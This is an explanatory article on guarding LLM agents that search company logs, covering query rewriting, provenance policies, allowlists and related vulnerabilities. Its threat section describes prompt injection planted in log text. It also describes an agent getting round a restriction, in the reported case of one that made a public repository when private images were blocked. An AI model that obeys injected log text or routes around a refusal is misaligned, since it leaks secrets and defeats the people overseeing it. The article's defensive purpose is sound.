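# Query rewriting and field redaction for LLM agents that search sensitive logs

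## Why do agents that search logs need server-side guards?

Query rewriting and field redaction are two ways for a server to limit what a language model can read when it searches a company's logs. Logs are records of events, such as requests, errors and logins, that programs write as they run. Engineers search them to find out why something broke, and security teams use them to trace who did what. Companies now give some of this searching to LLM agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next call. But logs often contain passwords, access tokens and personal data, much of it recorded unintentionally.

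A server-side guard is a check or change that the server makes to a search or its results, and that the model's output cannot alter. Query rewriting changes a submitted query before it runs, usually by adding conditions that narrow the results. Redaction withholds sensitive content from the results. Other guards restrict which logs and commands the agent may use, how far back it may search and how much it may fetch.

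### One record and one investigation

A fictional online shop will serve as the example throughout. It keeps its logs in a log store, a searchable database of event records (Splunk, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are well-known products of this kind). The store has three indexes. An index is a named collection of records and the usual unit of access permission, so the shop can let a role search one index and not another. The shop's applications write to app-logs, its login system writes to auth-logs, and audit-logs holds a record of every administrative change. One record in app-logs looks like this:

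```
timestamp:   2026-10-06T23:41:07Z
service:     payments-api
client_ip:   203.0.113.24
user_email:  m.keller@example.com
message:     charge failed, card gateway returned 401;
             customer request headers:
             Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-9f3c71
```

The first four fields each hold one kind of value, so a rule can refer to them by name. The message is free text, and here it contains a bearer token, a string that a customer's browser or app sends in place of a password. Anyone who has the token can act as that customer until it expires. The token is in the log because the shop's error handler copies the request headers into the message whenever a charge fails, which helps with debugging.

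Suppose an engineer asks an agent in the morning why payments failed last night. The agent can't query the log store directly, so it calls a tool server, which runs the search. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. The agent first searches app-logs for errors from payments-api between 22:00 and 06:00. The search returns 400 records, nearly all with the same 401 code, which means that the card gateway rejected a credential. The agent therefore searches auth-logs for the account that payments-api uses at the gateway, and finds that its last successful login was at 23:35. A third search, in audit-logs, shows that an administrator replaced the account's key at 23:36. The agent then stops searching and reports that the key is bad.

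*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, describes this loop in general terms. The model reasons about a goal, acts, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. The steps before the final answer matter most for privacy. To give the engineer a short answer about a key, the agent read the customer email addresses, IP addresses and bearer tokens in 400 records. The answer needed none of this data, and a filter on the final answer would have found nothing to remove.

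Some products restrict the agent more tightly by having a developer write the queries beforehand, so that the model only decides when to run them. In a walkthrough from Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, a developer investigates intermittent errors on a shop's search page by asking a coding assistant what errors the service is throwing. The assistant calls a tool that runs a query the developer has already written and returns the five most frequent groups of errors, with the error message and the place in the code. The message shows that the code used a text field in a calculation that does not accept one. This approach limits what the agent can investigate, because nobody can write the follow-up queries before knowing the first result. Many tool servers therefore let the model write its own queries.

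### How common agent access has become

The evidence that agents search logs comes from companies that sell the tools, and it is stronger on whether the tools are available than on how much they are used. *Splunk MCP Server 2.0* (Radidiya) announces that Splunk's tool server now comes preinstalled with version 10.6 of its cloud service. Its main tool runs queries the agent writes, and another turns a plain-language question into a short list of indexes likely to hold the answer. ClickHouse documents a built-in MCP server for ClickStack that lets an assistant search logs with raw SQL, at up to 600 requests a minute per user. Snowflake's *Connect AI Agents to Your Telemetry with the Observe MCP Server* (2026) suggests that people may no longer be the main readers of telemetry, the data that running systems emit. It also describes customers' agents that query production data on their own when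 an alert fires.

Snowflake has changed its product in a way that directly affects the need for guards. In the older version, an agent sent a question to Snowflake's own model, which interpreted it and returned an answer. The agent had no permission to explore the data sets. The new version removes the intermediary model, mostly to save money, and agents use the same interfaces as the product's front end.

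None of these accounts counts customers or agent queries, so the share of companies that work this way is unknown. But Radidiya concedes that engineers are already pointing assistants at Splunk "whether they were approved or not", which a vendor seems unlikely to invent.

### How secrets get into logs

Passwords usually get into logs as part of something larger that a developer chose to log. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* warns about compound objects and arbitrary transmitted data. For example, a programmer may log a whole request to see why it failed, including a header that contains the user's session token. *CWE-532*, a practitioner's page about that entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds failed logins, error messages containing credentials, debug output and database query logs. Personal data gets into logs in the same ways, and also through free-text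 messages typed by customers or support workers. The Home Office guidance adds that a log platform exposes all this data to people who have no legal right to see it.

Even large companies with competent security teams have logged passwords by mistake. In May 2018 GitHub told some users to reset their passwords because a bug in the reset function had written them in plain text to internal logs. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Exposed Passwords of Some Users*, the company found the bug in a regular audit and described the number of affected users as "small". Two days after GitHub's emails, Twitter asked all its users to consider changing their passwords. Twitter stores passwords only in hashed form, a one-way scrambling that lets a site check a password without keeping it, but a bug wrote them to an internal log before the hashing was complete, as Krebs on Security (2018) reported. Twitter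 saw no sign of misuse, according to Fortune (2018). Both companies protected their password databases properly, but the passwords leaked into logs before reaching them.

Facebook's case is the best documented because it ended in an official finding by Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024). On its core servers, Facebook ran a "sanitisation framework" that looked for sensitive values and replaced them with harmless text before anything reached a log. Facebook Lite, a version of the app for slow networks, passed its traffic through separate servers first. Those servers were designed not to log sensitive data, but they began logging it after code changes in November and December 2018. According to the decision, a security engineer found a small set of passwords during a routine review on 7 January 2019 and a much larger set on 31 January.

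The company, now called Meta, then searched its systems and found plaintext passwords in about 109 data tables. Any employee with a business reason could query 57 of them. Meta told the regulator that it had not restricted access further because nothing indicated that the tables held passwords, which were mostly inside longer strings and did not look like passwords. Meta's investigators manually reviewed every query that might have returned user data, about 118,000 queries from some 3,850 employees, and found no evidence of abuse.

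The Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €91 million, of which €75 million was for inadequate security, €8 million for failing to report the larger breach, and €8 million for failing to document both breaches. It also held that access by Meta's own staff was enough to make this an unauthorised disclosure. By that reasoning, a company that gives an agent an ordinary employee's view of its logs has probably widened the exposure already, before the agent does anything wrong. Meta's remedy of reviewing each query by hand could not keep up with agents, since at ClickStack's ceiling of 600 requests a minute, one user's agent could send 118,000 requests in a little over three hours.

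### What happens to a value after the model reads it

When a tool result contains a secret, the secret enters the model's context, the text that the model works from. Unless the company runs the model itself, the next request sends that text to the model's provider. The agent's software usually saves the secret in a transcript of the session. The agent may also repeat it in its report, in a ticket, or in notes for a later session.

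Coding agents, which have been widely used for longer, show where such copies end up. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports a study by the security company Apiiro, which found 2,539 secrets in publicly posted settings files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code had saved commands that developers had approved for reuse, including the passwords and keys in them. Apiiro found more secrets in chat transcripts, memory files and handover notes. In TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, researchers at Glow Security describe agents that posted screenshots to public repositories when they had to show reviewers a visual change. One set included a utility company's billing records.

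Log data is also harder to delete once an agent copies it into a transcript or a ticket. Meta estimated that 98 percent of the logged Facebook Lite passwords were in tables that deleted their contents within 90 days. A copy outside such tables has a different deletion schedule or none, and the log's owner may not know it exists.

### Four cases the guards must handle

Probably the most common problem is that an agent fetches too much data by mistake. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, collected all the variables on the PC instead, and leaked live passwords. The equivalent in the shop's store is a query for every field of every record from the past month when the agent needed only six fields from an eight-hour period. A guard solves this problem by trimming the query or masking the results.

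An agent can also follow instructions from outsiders, who write some of the text in a log, such as the username in a failed login or the user-agent string a browser sends. When an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. For example, a line in app-logs could tell the agent to look up administrators' tokens in auth-logs. If the agent obeys, the engineer who asked about payments has done nothing wrong and may not notice.

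Sometimes the user oversteps. Suppose a support worker at the shop is allowed to search app-logs but not auth-logs. If the agent connects to the store through a shared account with rights to both, the worker can ask it for a colleague's login history and get it. The agent is doing what the user wants, so a guard has to check which user made the request.

Finally, an agent may itself seek data beyond its task. Suppose the store refuses the payments agent's query on auth-logs. A careless agent would report the refusal, but one seeking the data would look for a saved search or another tool that reaches the same records. The agents in TechRadar's account were trying to please their reviewers, but one of them worked around a restriction in a similar way. GitHub would not display images from a private repository, so the agent created a public one. A guard against this behaviour must withstand repeated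 and varied attempts, which is much harder than stopping one careless query.

### Where a control can sit

Sensitive fields can be redacted as early as when a program writes the log. A secret that never reaches the store cannot leak from it. But the redaction code must cover every path by which records arrive, and Facebook's framework missed one. Redacting at this stage also does nothing for records already in the store, and it removes the value for everyone, including an investigator who needs to know whether two failed payments involved the same token.

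The log store can apply its own rules to limit which indexes a role may search, which records it may see (document-level security) and which fields it may see (field-level security). These rules apply to every program that connects, whichever tool server it uses. Radidiya says that Splunk's tools run as the user who called them, so an agent can see only what its analyst can see. That solves the problem of the support worker with the shared account. It does little to stop an agent from fetching too much, because the analyst's permissions cover a whole job and a single task needs only a small part of them. Lahjouji and Colaco count this gap between the authority an agent holds and what a task requires among the main reasons agents make privacy harder to enforce.

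A company can use the tool server to apply stricter limits to an agent than to the person it acts for. Splunk's tool server checks each query against an allowlist of safe commands, limits calls per minute, stops calls that run too long and sets a default number of rows for callers who do not specify one. A tool server can also rewrite queries before they run and mask values in the results. However, these controls apply only to searches that go through the tool server. Radidiya mentions an engineer whose script bypasses it by feeding search results straight into a model.

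Many teams start by putting restrictions in the model's instructions, such as "do not read auth-logs" or "do not repeat tokens", because this takes only a sentence. But the model reads that sentence as text alongside the user's request and the contents of the logs, so it influences the next call without controlling access. If the model writes a forbidden query anyway, through a misreading, an injected line or persistence, the instruction doesn't stop the tool server from running it. In Splunk, by contrast, a role without permission for a tool can neither see it in the list nor call it. A useful test is to assume that the model will write the worst query it can and check what the server returns. Instructions are still useful because an agent that knows to begin with app-logs, and to ask for eight hours rather than a month, runs into the guards less often.

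## How does a server rewrite an agent's query?

If the payments agent queries app-logs for every record, the server can rewrite the query by adding a condition that limits the search to records from payments-api.

### From INGRES to log stores

Stonebraker and Wong described this method in 1974, in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, for INGRES, a database they were building at Berkeley. In their simplest example, an employee called Smith may see only his own row in a table of employees. When he asks for Jones's salary, INGRES changes the condition `name = Jones` to `name = Jones AND name = Smith`. No row satisfies both conditions, so Smith gets an empty answer.

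For more complicated rules, an administrator gives each user a set of permissions. Each permission is a list of columns with a condition on the rows. When a query arrives, INGRES finds every column it uses, including columns that appear only in its conditions. This matters because someone who asks for the names of everyone earning over 30,000 learns about salaries without the query returning any. INGRES then selects the permissions that cover all those columns and combines their conditions (Q1 to Qn) with the user's own condition, Q:

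```
Q AND (Q1 OR Q2 OR ... OR Qn)
```

A row has to satisfy only one of the permissions. Because AND joins the permissions to Q, nothing the user writes in Q can widen access. INGRES can then run the rewritten query with no further checks. Stonebraker and Wong expected the added overhead to be negligible in most cases, since an extra condition often means the database reads less, but they reasoned this from the design and did not measure it.

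Oracle later built the idea into a commercial product, the Virtual Private Database, which attaches the rule to the table. As Byun explains in *Access Control by Query Modification* (2004), an administrator writes a policy function for the table. Whenever someone queries that table, Oracle calls the function, adds the condition it returns to the query, and runs the modified query. In Byun's example, the function returns nothing for an administrator and `owner = USER` for everyone else. The function can also use facts about the session, such as a customer number that Oracle looked up at login.

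The equivalent in log stores is called document-level security. According to Elastic's *Controlling access at the document and field level*, an administrator can give a role a query written in the same language as ordinary searches, and members of the role see only the records that match it. The query can contain a placeholder that Elasticsearch fills with the username or other details of the authenticated user. If a user has several roles, Elasticsearch joins their queries with OR, as INGRES did. An administrator who gives an agent a second role to fix an unrelated problem can therefore accidentally let it read every record in an index, if the new role covers the same index and has no query.

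Some companies put a proxy in front of a system that lacks such rules. Prometheus, which stores measurements, and Loki, which stores logs, attach labels such as `team="payments"` to their data. A label-enforcing proxy parses each query and adds the required label wherever the query selects data. If a query divides the number of errors by the number of requests, the proxy must add the label to both halves.

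### The steps, and a worked example

A tool server that rewrites queries for an agent goes through these steps:

1. **Identify the caller.** The server takes the caller's identity from the credentials that came with the request and looks up the conditions for that person and agent. It ignores anything the model writes about who is asking.
2. **Parse the query.** A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, in which each operator is a node and the things it combines are its branches. If the parser cannot read the query, the server refuses it.
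3. **Resolve every data source.** The server lists all the indexes that the query will read. The agent may have written a wildcard such as `*-logs`, an alias for several indexes, or a subsearch (a query nested inside another), so there may be more of them than the text suggests.
4. **Attach the conditions.** For each source, the server adds the mandatory conditions to the tree so that a record must satisfy them as well as the agent's own.
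5. **Serialise the tree.** The server generates new query text from the tree and discards the agent's text, so it runs exactly what it checked.
6. **Run the new query.**
7. **Record both versions.** Anyone who later wonders why a search found nothing can compare what the agent asked with what the server ran.

Suppose the shop's rules let the payments agent see only payments-api's records in app-logs, and only logins by service accounts (the accounts that programs use) in auth-logs. The agent searches both indexes at once for 401 errors and failed logins. In Query DSL, Elasticsearch's JSON query language, it writes:

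```
GET /app-logs,auth-logs/_search
{
  "query": {
    "bool": {
      "should": [
        { "match": { "message": "401" } },
        { "term":  { "outcome": "failure" } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `should` list means that a record has to match at least one of the two conditions. The server turns this into:

```
GET /app-logs,auth-logs/_search
{
  "query": {
    "bool": {
      "must": [
        { "bool": { "should": [
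          { "match": { "message": "401" } },
          { "term":  { "outcome": "failure" } }
        ] } }
      ],
      "filter": [
        { "bool": { "should": [
          { "bool": { "filter": [
            { "term": { "_index": "app-logs" } },
            { "term": { "service": "payments-api" } }
          ] } },
          { "bool": { "filter": [
            { "term": { "_index": "auth-logs" } },
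            { "term": { "account_type": "service" } }
          ] } }
        ] } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent's query is now inside `must`, unchanged. The `filter` lets a record through if it is in app-logs and comes from payments-api, or if it is in auth-logs and concerns a service account. It excludes records from every other index, so the agent can't search a new index until someone writes a rule for it.

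Adding the filter to the agent's own `bool` block would make the query shorter but change which records it matches. When a `bool` block contains only `should` conditions, Elasticsearch requires a record to match at least one of them. If the block also has a `filter`, those conditions become optional by default, so the search would return every permitted record, including all the successful payments.

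The rewriter must also check everything outside the `query` block, because such checks often fail by overlooking one part of a request. For example, an Elasticsearch request can include a global aggregation, which computes totals over every record in the searched indexes regardless of the query. The tool server must refuse such a request unless the store applies its own document-level rule.

### Why adding text is unsafe

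A developer in a hurry might skip the parser and add the condition to the end of the query. Suppose the agent searches a SQL table of the shop's application logs for two kinds of error, and the server adds the last line:

```
SELECT timestamp, message FROM app_logs
WHERE message LIKE '%401%' OR message LIKE '%timeout%'
AND service = 'payments-api'
```

SQL applies AND before OR, so the database reads the condition like this:

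```
message LIKE '%401%'
OR (message LIKE '%timeout%' AND service = 'payments-api')
```

The added clause limits only the timeouts. Any record containing 401 satisfies the first branch, whichever service wrote it, so the agent receives 401 errors from the whole company. The agent's query was ordinary, since investigators often search for either of two errors.

The same query text can be safe in one language and unsafe in another. Splunk's `search` command applies OR before AND, which happens to give the intended result here, but its `where` command applies AND first, as SQL does. Elasticsearch's query strings, an alternative to its JSON queries, don't reliably follow either order, and Elastic recommends using parentheses.

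Parentheses around the agent's condition would fix this example, but text added to the end of a query would still be in the wrong place if the query ends with a sorting clause, a comment or a second SELECT. The server would need code for every such case, whereas a parser for the query language already handles them. In a syntax tree, the server can put the mandatory condition above the agent's whole condition, so operator precedence no longer matters.

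### How a correct rewrite can mislead the agent

Even a perfect rewrite changes the question the agent asked. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues explain this problem in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, using a distinction that Rizvi and others drew in 2004. In the Truman model, named after the film about a man who does not know his world is a stage set, the database silently narrows each query to the data the user may see. If D is the whole database and Du is the permitted part, a user who submits query Q receives Q(Du). In the non-Truman model, the user receives either Q(D) or a refusal.

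Kanza and colleagues give the example of Alice, a student who may see only her own grades. If she asks for the highest grade in her database course, a Truman system returns the highest grade she received, and she may conclude that she is top of the class. In a similar example from Byun, a student asks who has higher grades than hers and gets an empty list.

The payments agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the engineer asks whether anyone tried to break into a staff account last night. The agent searches auth-logs for failed logins by staff, the server adds the condition that limits the agent to service accounts, and the store returns zero records. As far as the agent can tell, the search succeeded, so it reports that there were no failed logins, even though there may have been hundreds. If the engineer ran the search herself, she might remember that her role cannot see staff accounts,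 but she sees only the agent's summary, not the query. The agent may also drop the break-in theory and use its remaining searches to investigate something else.

Narrowing can also make the answer depend on how the agent phrases the question. In one example from Stonebraker and Wong, a user is allowed to see only the names and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. If he asks for those employees by comparing two copies of the employee table, INGRES adds the condition to both copies, so he gets only those whose managers also earn more than their own managers. If he asks for all names and salaries, INGRES adds the condition once, and he gets everyone he is allowed to see.

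When a server hides some records, a query about what did not happen can return wrong results. *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a query that lists all customers and subtracts those aged 25 or over. The correct answer is only Jack. But the policy hides the age of another customer, Nick, who is 34, so the database does not subtract him and he appears in the answer too. In the shop, an agent might look for accounts that failed to log in and never succeeded afterwards. If the server hides some of the successes, the agent will report people who just mistyped a password before logging in.

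### Refusing the query or adding a notice

Refusing a query avoids all these errors, but the server has to determine which queries to refuse. Rizvi and others proposed that the administrator define views, which are stored queries that describe the permitted data. A query is valid if some query on those views alone would always give the same answer. If the only view shows students their own grades, student 11 may ask for their own average but not the class average. Kanza and colleagues point out that this test can take a very long time, and that for some queries no program can settle it.

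Guarnieri and Basin (2014), in *Optimal Security-Aware Query Processing*, compared the two models for the best possible query-answering algorithms. For yes-or-no questions, the models are closely related, and in sufficiently powerful query languages they coincide. They differ for queries that return records, which are most of the queries in an investigation.

A log server can use a cruder test and accept a query only if the agent has already included the mandatory conditions for each index. Otherwise, it refuses the query and states what is missing. This rejects some harmless queries, but the check is quick, and the agent can use the error message to correct the query and try again. Because the agent wrote the conditions itself, its query shows how the search was limited, for example to service accounts.

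Alternatively, the server can narrow the query and tell the agent. Wang and colleagues' criterion for a secure algorithm limits what this notice can safely contain. They call an algorithm secure if it always gives the same answer for two databases that differ only in hidden data. A notice such as "3 records hidden" fails this test, because an agent could search for failed logins by one named employee and learn from the notice how many there were. A notice that appears only when the server has removed something also fails, because the agent can infer that at least one hidden record exists.

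A notice that describes the rule, such as "this role sees only service accounts in auth-logs", passes if the server attaches it to every search of that index, even when the rule removed nothing. The notice reveals the policy, which is seldom secret, but nothing about the records. Wang and colleagues also proved that if each single answer is secure, no combination of answers reveals more, even when several users pool their results. This is reassuring when an agent can run thousands of queries, but the proof doesn't cover attackers who change the data between queries, which is a risk for the many logs that outsiders can write to.

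The fixed notice seems the better default for the shop's ordinary searches, because the agent can still make progress. The tool server should refuse queries that count records or look for missing ones if the mandatory conditions would narrow the search. It should also show the notice directly to the engineer, since the model may leave it out of its summary.

### Rules about how records combine

Every condition so far tests one record at a time, so none can enforce a rule about the result as a whole. For example, the shop might let an agent count failed payments for each service, provided that every count covers at least three customers.

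*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposed a framework for such rules called data flow control. Its first policy language, FlowGuard, let an administrator state a condition on the records behind each row of a result. If the condition failed, the database dropped the row or stopped the query. In one policy against prompt injection, every table had a column showing whether someone had checked the row for malicious text, and the database dropped any result that depended on an unchecked row. With most logs, this policy would drop too many results, because outsiders write part of so many records.

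*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) presents a fuller version, with a policy language called PGN and a rewriting layer called Passant. PGN policies are conditions on provenance, which means the input records behind each output row and how the query combined them. If a query joins a customer record c to two payments, p1 and p2, and adds up the payments, the provenance of the total is c·p1 + c·p2, where the dot stands for a join and the plus sign for addition. A database may add up the payments before the join to save time, which gives c·(p1 + p2). The total is the same, but a policy that counted mentions of records would get four from the first expression and three from the second. PGN policies therefore apply to the expanded list of products, called monomials (here c·p1 and c·p2), which stays the same however the database runs the query.

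In its basic form, a policy has three parts, (S, B, F). S names the source tables to which it applies. B is a true-or-false condition on M(o), the list of monomials behind output row o. If B(M(o)) is true, the row stays in the result. If not, F specifies whether to remove the row, replace it or stop the query. When several policies apply, a row has to satisfy all of them. The shop's rule would look like this in PGN:

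```
SOURCE app_logs
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT app_logs.user_email) >= 3
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Other clauses let a policy use data from other tables, such as the list of users and their roles, or control what an agent writes. In Summers and Wu's running example, an agent prepares a tax return. One policy stops it from entering an expense without a matching receipt, and another stops it from deducting more than half the cost of a meal.

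The obvious way to enforce a policy is to compute the provenance of every row and check it afterwards. This is slow because the database has to produce a separate copy of each output row for every combination of records behind it. A count of 400 failed payments becomes 400 rows, and Summers and Wu cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times. Passant has two faster methods:

- **Partial-Push** computes the policy's totals on the relevant input table first and then joins them to the result, so the database handles far fewer rows. It works with any kind of total, but it reads the input tables a second time and cannot push the calculation down through nested totals.
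- **Full-Push** computes the policy's totals during the original query. Each source record starts with a value, such as 1 for a count or a one-item set for a count of distinct values. Joins multiply these values and grouping adds them up. The policy's totals have to be of a kind that the database can build from partial results in this way, as it can with counts and sums.

Suppose the agent asks how many 401 errors each service had:

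```
SELECT service, COUNT(*) AS failures
FROM app_logs
WHERE message LIKE '%401%'
GROUP BY service
```

In simplified form, Full-Push turns this into:

```
SELECT service, failures FROM (
  SELECT service, COUNT(*) AS failures,
         COUNT(DISTINCT user_email) AS customers
  FROM app_logs
  WHERE message LIKE '%401%'
  GROUP BY service
) AS t
WHERE customers >= 3
```

The inner query counts failures and customers in the same pass. The outer query then drops any service with fewer than three customers and leaves the customer count out of the answer.

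### What the measurements show

Summers and Wu tested Passant with TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, on five databases: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. In the detailed test on DuckDB, Full-Push added less than 10 percent to the running time of every query except one. That query contained an EXISTS condition, which lets a database stop at the first matching record, but Passant has to turn it into a full join to keep all the provenance. Computing the provenance by rewriting the query, then checking it afterwards, added between 2,000 and 75,000 percent to the running time of the worst queries.

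Queries with Full-Push ran slightly faster than the originals on average across the five databases. Partial-Push was faster than Full-Push only when policies used many columns and joins produced large intermediate results. Summers and Wu also tested a million copies of one policy with different thresholds. Passant reduced them to the strictest one, so the running time stayed constant.

These results show that a database can enforce a simple policy without slowing down much. They come from Passant's own developers, and the main tests used a single policy that never removed a row. Summers and Wu chose it as the worst case for speed, since removing rows saves work. But the policy involved only one column of one table, and none of the tests used logs.

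Another test compared Passant with GPT-5.2, a language model, at deciding whether each of 1,000 database updates was allowed. Both made every decision correctly, but Passant was about a hundred times faster. The test therefore supports rewriting for its speed. The argument that rewriting is also more reliable is that a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, which a model does not guarantee.

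Passant handles only monotonic queries in SQL-92, the 1992 version of the SQL standard. Roughly, a query is monotonic if adding a record to the database never removes a row from its result. A search for accounts with failed logins and no successful ones is not monotonic, because a new successful login can remove an account from the result. Database researchers have not agreed on how to define provenance for such queries, which Summers and Wu leave for later work.

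Passant also checks each query separately. A policy can forbid a query that joins app-logs to auth-logs by email address, but an agent with access to both could fetch the records in two searches and match them itself. Summers and colleagues list rules that span several queries as an open problem, along with extending data flow control to MCP tools. They think that sending complete provenance through MCP would add too much overhead and overload the agent's context.

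### What would have to change for log query languages

Log stores that accept SQL are the closest fit for a layer like Passant. ClickStack's tool server takes raw SQL from agents, so such a layer could in principle sit in front of it, although Summers and Wu did not test ClickHouse.

Splunk queries are harder to rewrite because they are pipelines, in which each command works on the output of the previous one. The server has to put the mandatory condition at the start. A command such as `stats count by service` keeps only the service and the count, so a later condition can't filter on the customer's email address. Commands that join or append a second search add a new source partway through the pipeline, and the server has to add a condition there too.

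To enforce policies on provenance, someone would have to define how each Splunk command passes provenance on. Filtering and grouping work much as they do in SQL, but Splunk also has commands whose results depend on the order of the records, such as those that compute running totals or gather events into sessions. Passant does not cover these commands either.

Log records also lack a fixed set of fields, so even simple conditions can fail. Suppose the shop excludes administrators' logins from searches of auth-logs by requiring that `account_type` not be `admin`. In Elasticsearch, a record with no `account_type` field satisfies this condition, so a search can return an administrator's login if the program that logged it omitted the field. A condition that names the permitted values, such as `account_type` equal to `service`, excludes records without the field. Missing fields also cause a policy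 that counts distinct customers to miss those whose email addresses appear only in the message text. The three-customer rule would then remove some counts that it should allow.

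## How do index and command allowlists work, and how have they failed?

Rewriting narrows what a query returns, but some queries should not run at all. A tool server can refuse them by checking each query against two lists. An index allowlist names the indexes the agent may read, and a command allowlist names the operations it may use.

Command allowlists matter most in languages such as Splunk's Search Processing Language (SPL), whose commands do more than search. `collect` copies results into another index, `outputlookup` writes them to a stored table, `sendemail` emails them and `delete` makes records unsearchable. An agent investigating failed payments needs none of these, so the shop could allow only `search`, `where`, `stats`, `fields`, `sort` and `head`.

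Some servers instead use a deny list, which names the forbidden commands and permits the rest. This interrupts fewer investigations, but it fails when its author forgets a command or an add-on introduces a new one. Splunk has long kept a list of risky commands for human users. A person who opens a link to a search containing one of these commands sees a warning and can choose to continue (Splunk, *SPL safeguards for risky commands*). Splunk (2026) disclosed in August that its AI Toolkit, a machine learning add-on, had not marked its `apply` command as risky. A user who could schedule searches could therefore make a search load an unsafe model file. Splunk rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 (high) on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and fixed it in version 6.0.0.

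### What the server must resolve before it compares names

The text of a query often does not show everything the query will read or do. Suppose the agent wants payment errors from addresses that also had failed logins:

```
search index=app-logs service=payments-api "401"
    [ search index=auth-logs outcome=failure
      | fields client_ip ]
| `summarise_errors`
```

A quick check would find only app-logs and the `search` command, so the server also has to check the subsearch in square brackets, which reads auth-logs. The name between backticks is a macro, a stored piece of query text that Splunk inserts before the search runs. If that text ends with `outputlookup`, the search writes to a table even though the agent's query contains no writing command. Agents are likely to come across macros because Splunk's *MCP Server tools* includes a tool that lists them.

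The same problem arises in several forms:

| In the query | What it can hide | What the server should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard, such as `*-logs` | An index that someone created yesterday | Expand it against the store's current indexes |
| Alias, such as `recent-errors` | One or more indexes under another name | Look up the indexes behind it |
| Subsearch or join | Another index, and more commands | Check the nested part as strictly as the rest |
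| Macro | Index names and commands | Expand it, and any macros inside it |
| Saved search | A whole query stored under a name | Fetch the stored query and check that |
| Remote cluster, such as `eu:auth-logs` | An index in another store | Compare the cluster and index names together |

Elasticsearch's `_resolve/index` call returns the indexes behind a wildcard or alias, which the tool server can check against the allowlist. The server should then search those indexes instead of the name the agent wrote, because an administrator could point the alias elsewhere between the check and the search. The server should also check searches that name no index, because Splunk runs them on the user's default indexes, which may include some that the agent should not read.

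Joins can also bypass a log store's own access rules. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41510* (2026), OpenSearch did not apply document-level security correctly to searches that joined parent and child records, so users could read records their role should not have let them see. OpenSearch fixed this in versions 2.19.4 and 3.2.0.

### Whose permissions the search uses

Splunk's tool server uses a design called identity pass-through, in which it passes the user's token to Splunk so that each search runs with that user's permissions. The main advantage is that Splunk itself decides which indexes the search may read, after expanding every macro and subsearch. A company using this design doesn't need separate index permissions for agents, and revoking a user's access also revokes their agent's. According to Splunk's *Connecting to the MCP Server and settings*, the tokens work only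 with the tool server, so an agent that obtains one can't use it to call Splunk directly.

However, pass-through gives the agent everything its user can read. A security analyst at the shop needs all three indexes, so a malicious log line that takes over her agent can reach all three. Pass-through also requires a user, so an agent that starts by itself when an alert fires needs its own account.

The design also depends on every part of the software using the right identity. A page in Splunk's AI Toolkit that showed the history of agent runs replaced the user's session key with a system token before searching. Users without an administrator or power-user role could therefore run searches with system-level privileges. Splunk rated the flaw, CVE-2026-76391, as high severity (8.3) and fixed it in version 6.0.0.

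The alternative is a shared service account, where the tool server keeps the index list. The open-source tool server *elasticsearch-mcp*, as described on its Glama directory page, connects to Elasticsearch with one API key for all its users. An administrator lists the permitted indexes in a setting, for example `logs-*,metrics-*`, and can add a deny list that takes priority. This lets a company give an agent less access than any of its users have, and it also works when no user is present.

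But every search then reaches Elasticsearch under the same account, so only the tool server can distinguish the support worker from the security analyst. If that check fails, the agent can reach whatever the key can reach. The project's author therefore recommends a dedicated key that can read only the permitted indexes, so Elasticsearch enforces the same list independently.

The shop could use both designs. When an employee is present, the search should run as that employee and be further limited to a shorter list of indexes for the task. An agent that runs unattended should have its own account with narrow permissions.

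### Splunk's current controls

Radidiya says that nobody can change the built-in safe commands on Splunk's command allowlist, but since version 1.3 administrators can add others and later disable or remove them. Every user can see the whole list, which helps them understand why the server rejected a query. Version 1.3 also added a second query language, SPL2, with the same guardrails.

Administrators can also decide which roles may use which tools. At the shop, support workers could have one tool that looks up a failed payment, while analysts have the general query tool. An app can register such tools with its own query template, but they stay hidden from assistants until someone enables them.

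Version 1.3 also added `rest` to the built-in list, according to Splunk's *MCP Server release notes*. The command reads information about Splunk itself, such as its settings, instead of searching an index. Radidiya argues for allowing it because it answers common questions, such as which apps the company has installed, how someone defined a saved search, or what a setting is. Because of pass-through, it runs with the user's own permissions.

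The case for forbidding `rest` is that an index allowlist doesn't cover the information it returns. If the user is an administrator, that information can include other users' names and roles and the text of their saved searches. Splunk's documentation suggests that administrators can disable the `splunk_get_user_info` tool to protect privileged information, but `rest` can read similar information in an ordinary Splunk search. Administrators can't remove `rest` from the command allowlist because its built-in entries are fixed.

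Like the other server, the deslicer project's open-source tool server for Splunk permits `rest` in its published code, although the project's *Security Implementation Summary* (2025) lists the command as forbidden. The payments agent doesn't need `rest`, so the shop should probably reserve it for agents that maintain Splunk.

### Commands inside subsearches

On 3 December 2025, Splunk (2025) disclosed a failure of its command allowlist, CVE-2025-20381. Versions of its tool server before 0.2.4 did not enforce the list inside subsearches, so a user could run a forbidden command by putting it in square brackets. Splunk rated the flaw 5.4 (medium).

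The score includes a small effect on the integrity and availability of data but none on confidentiality, probably because of pass-through. The forbidden command still ran with the user's permissions, so it could read only what the user could. With a shared account, a similar error in the index list could have exposed every index the account could reach.

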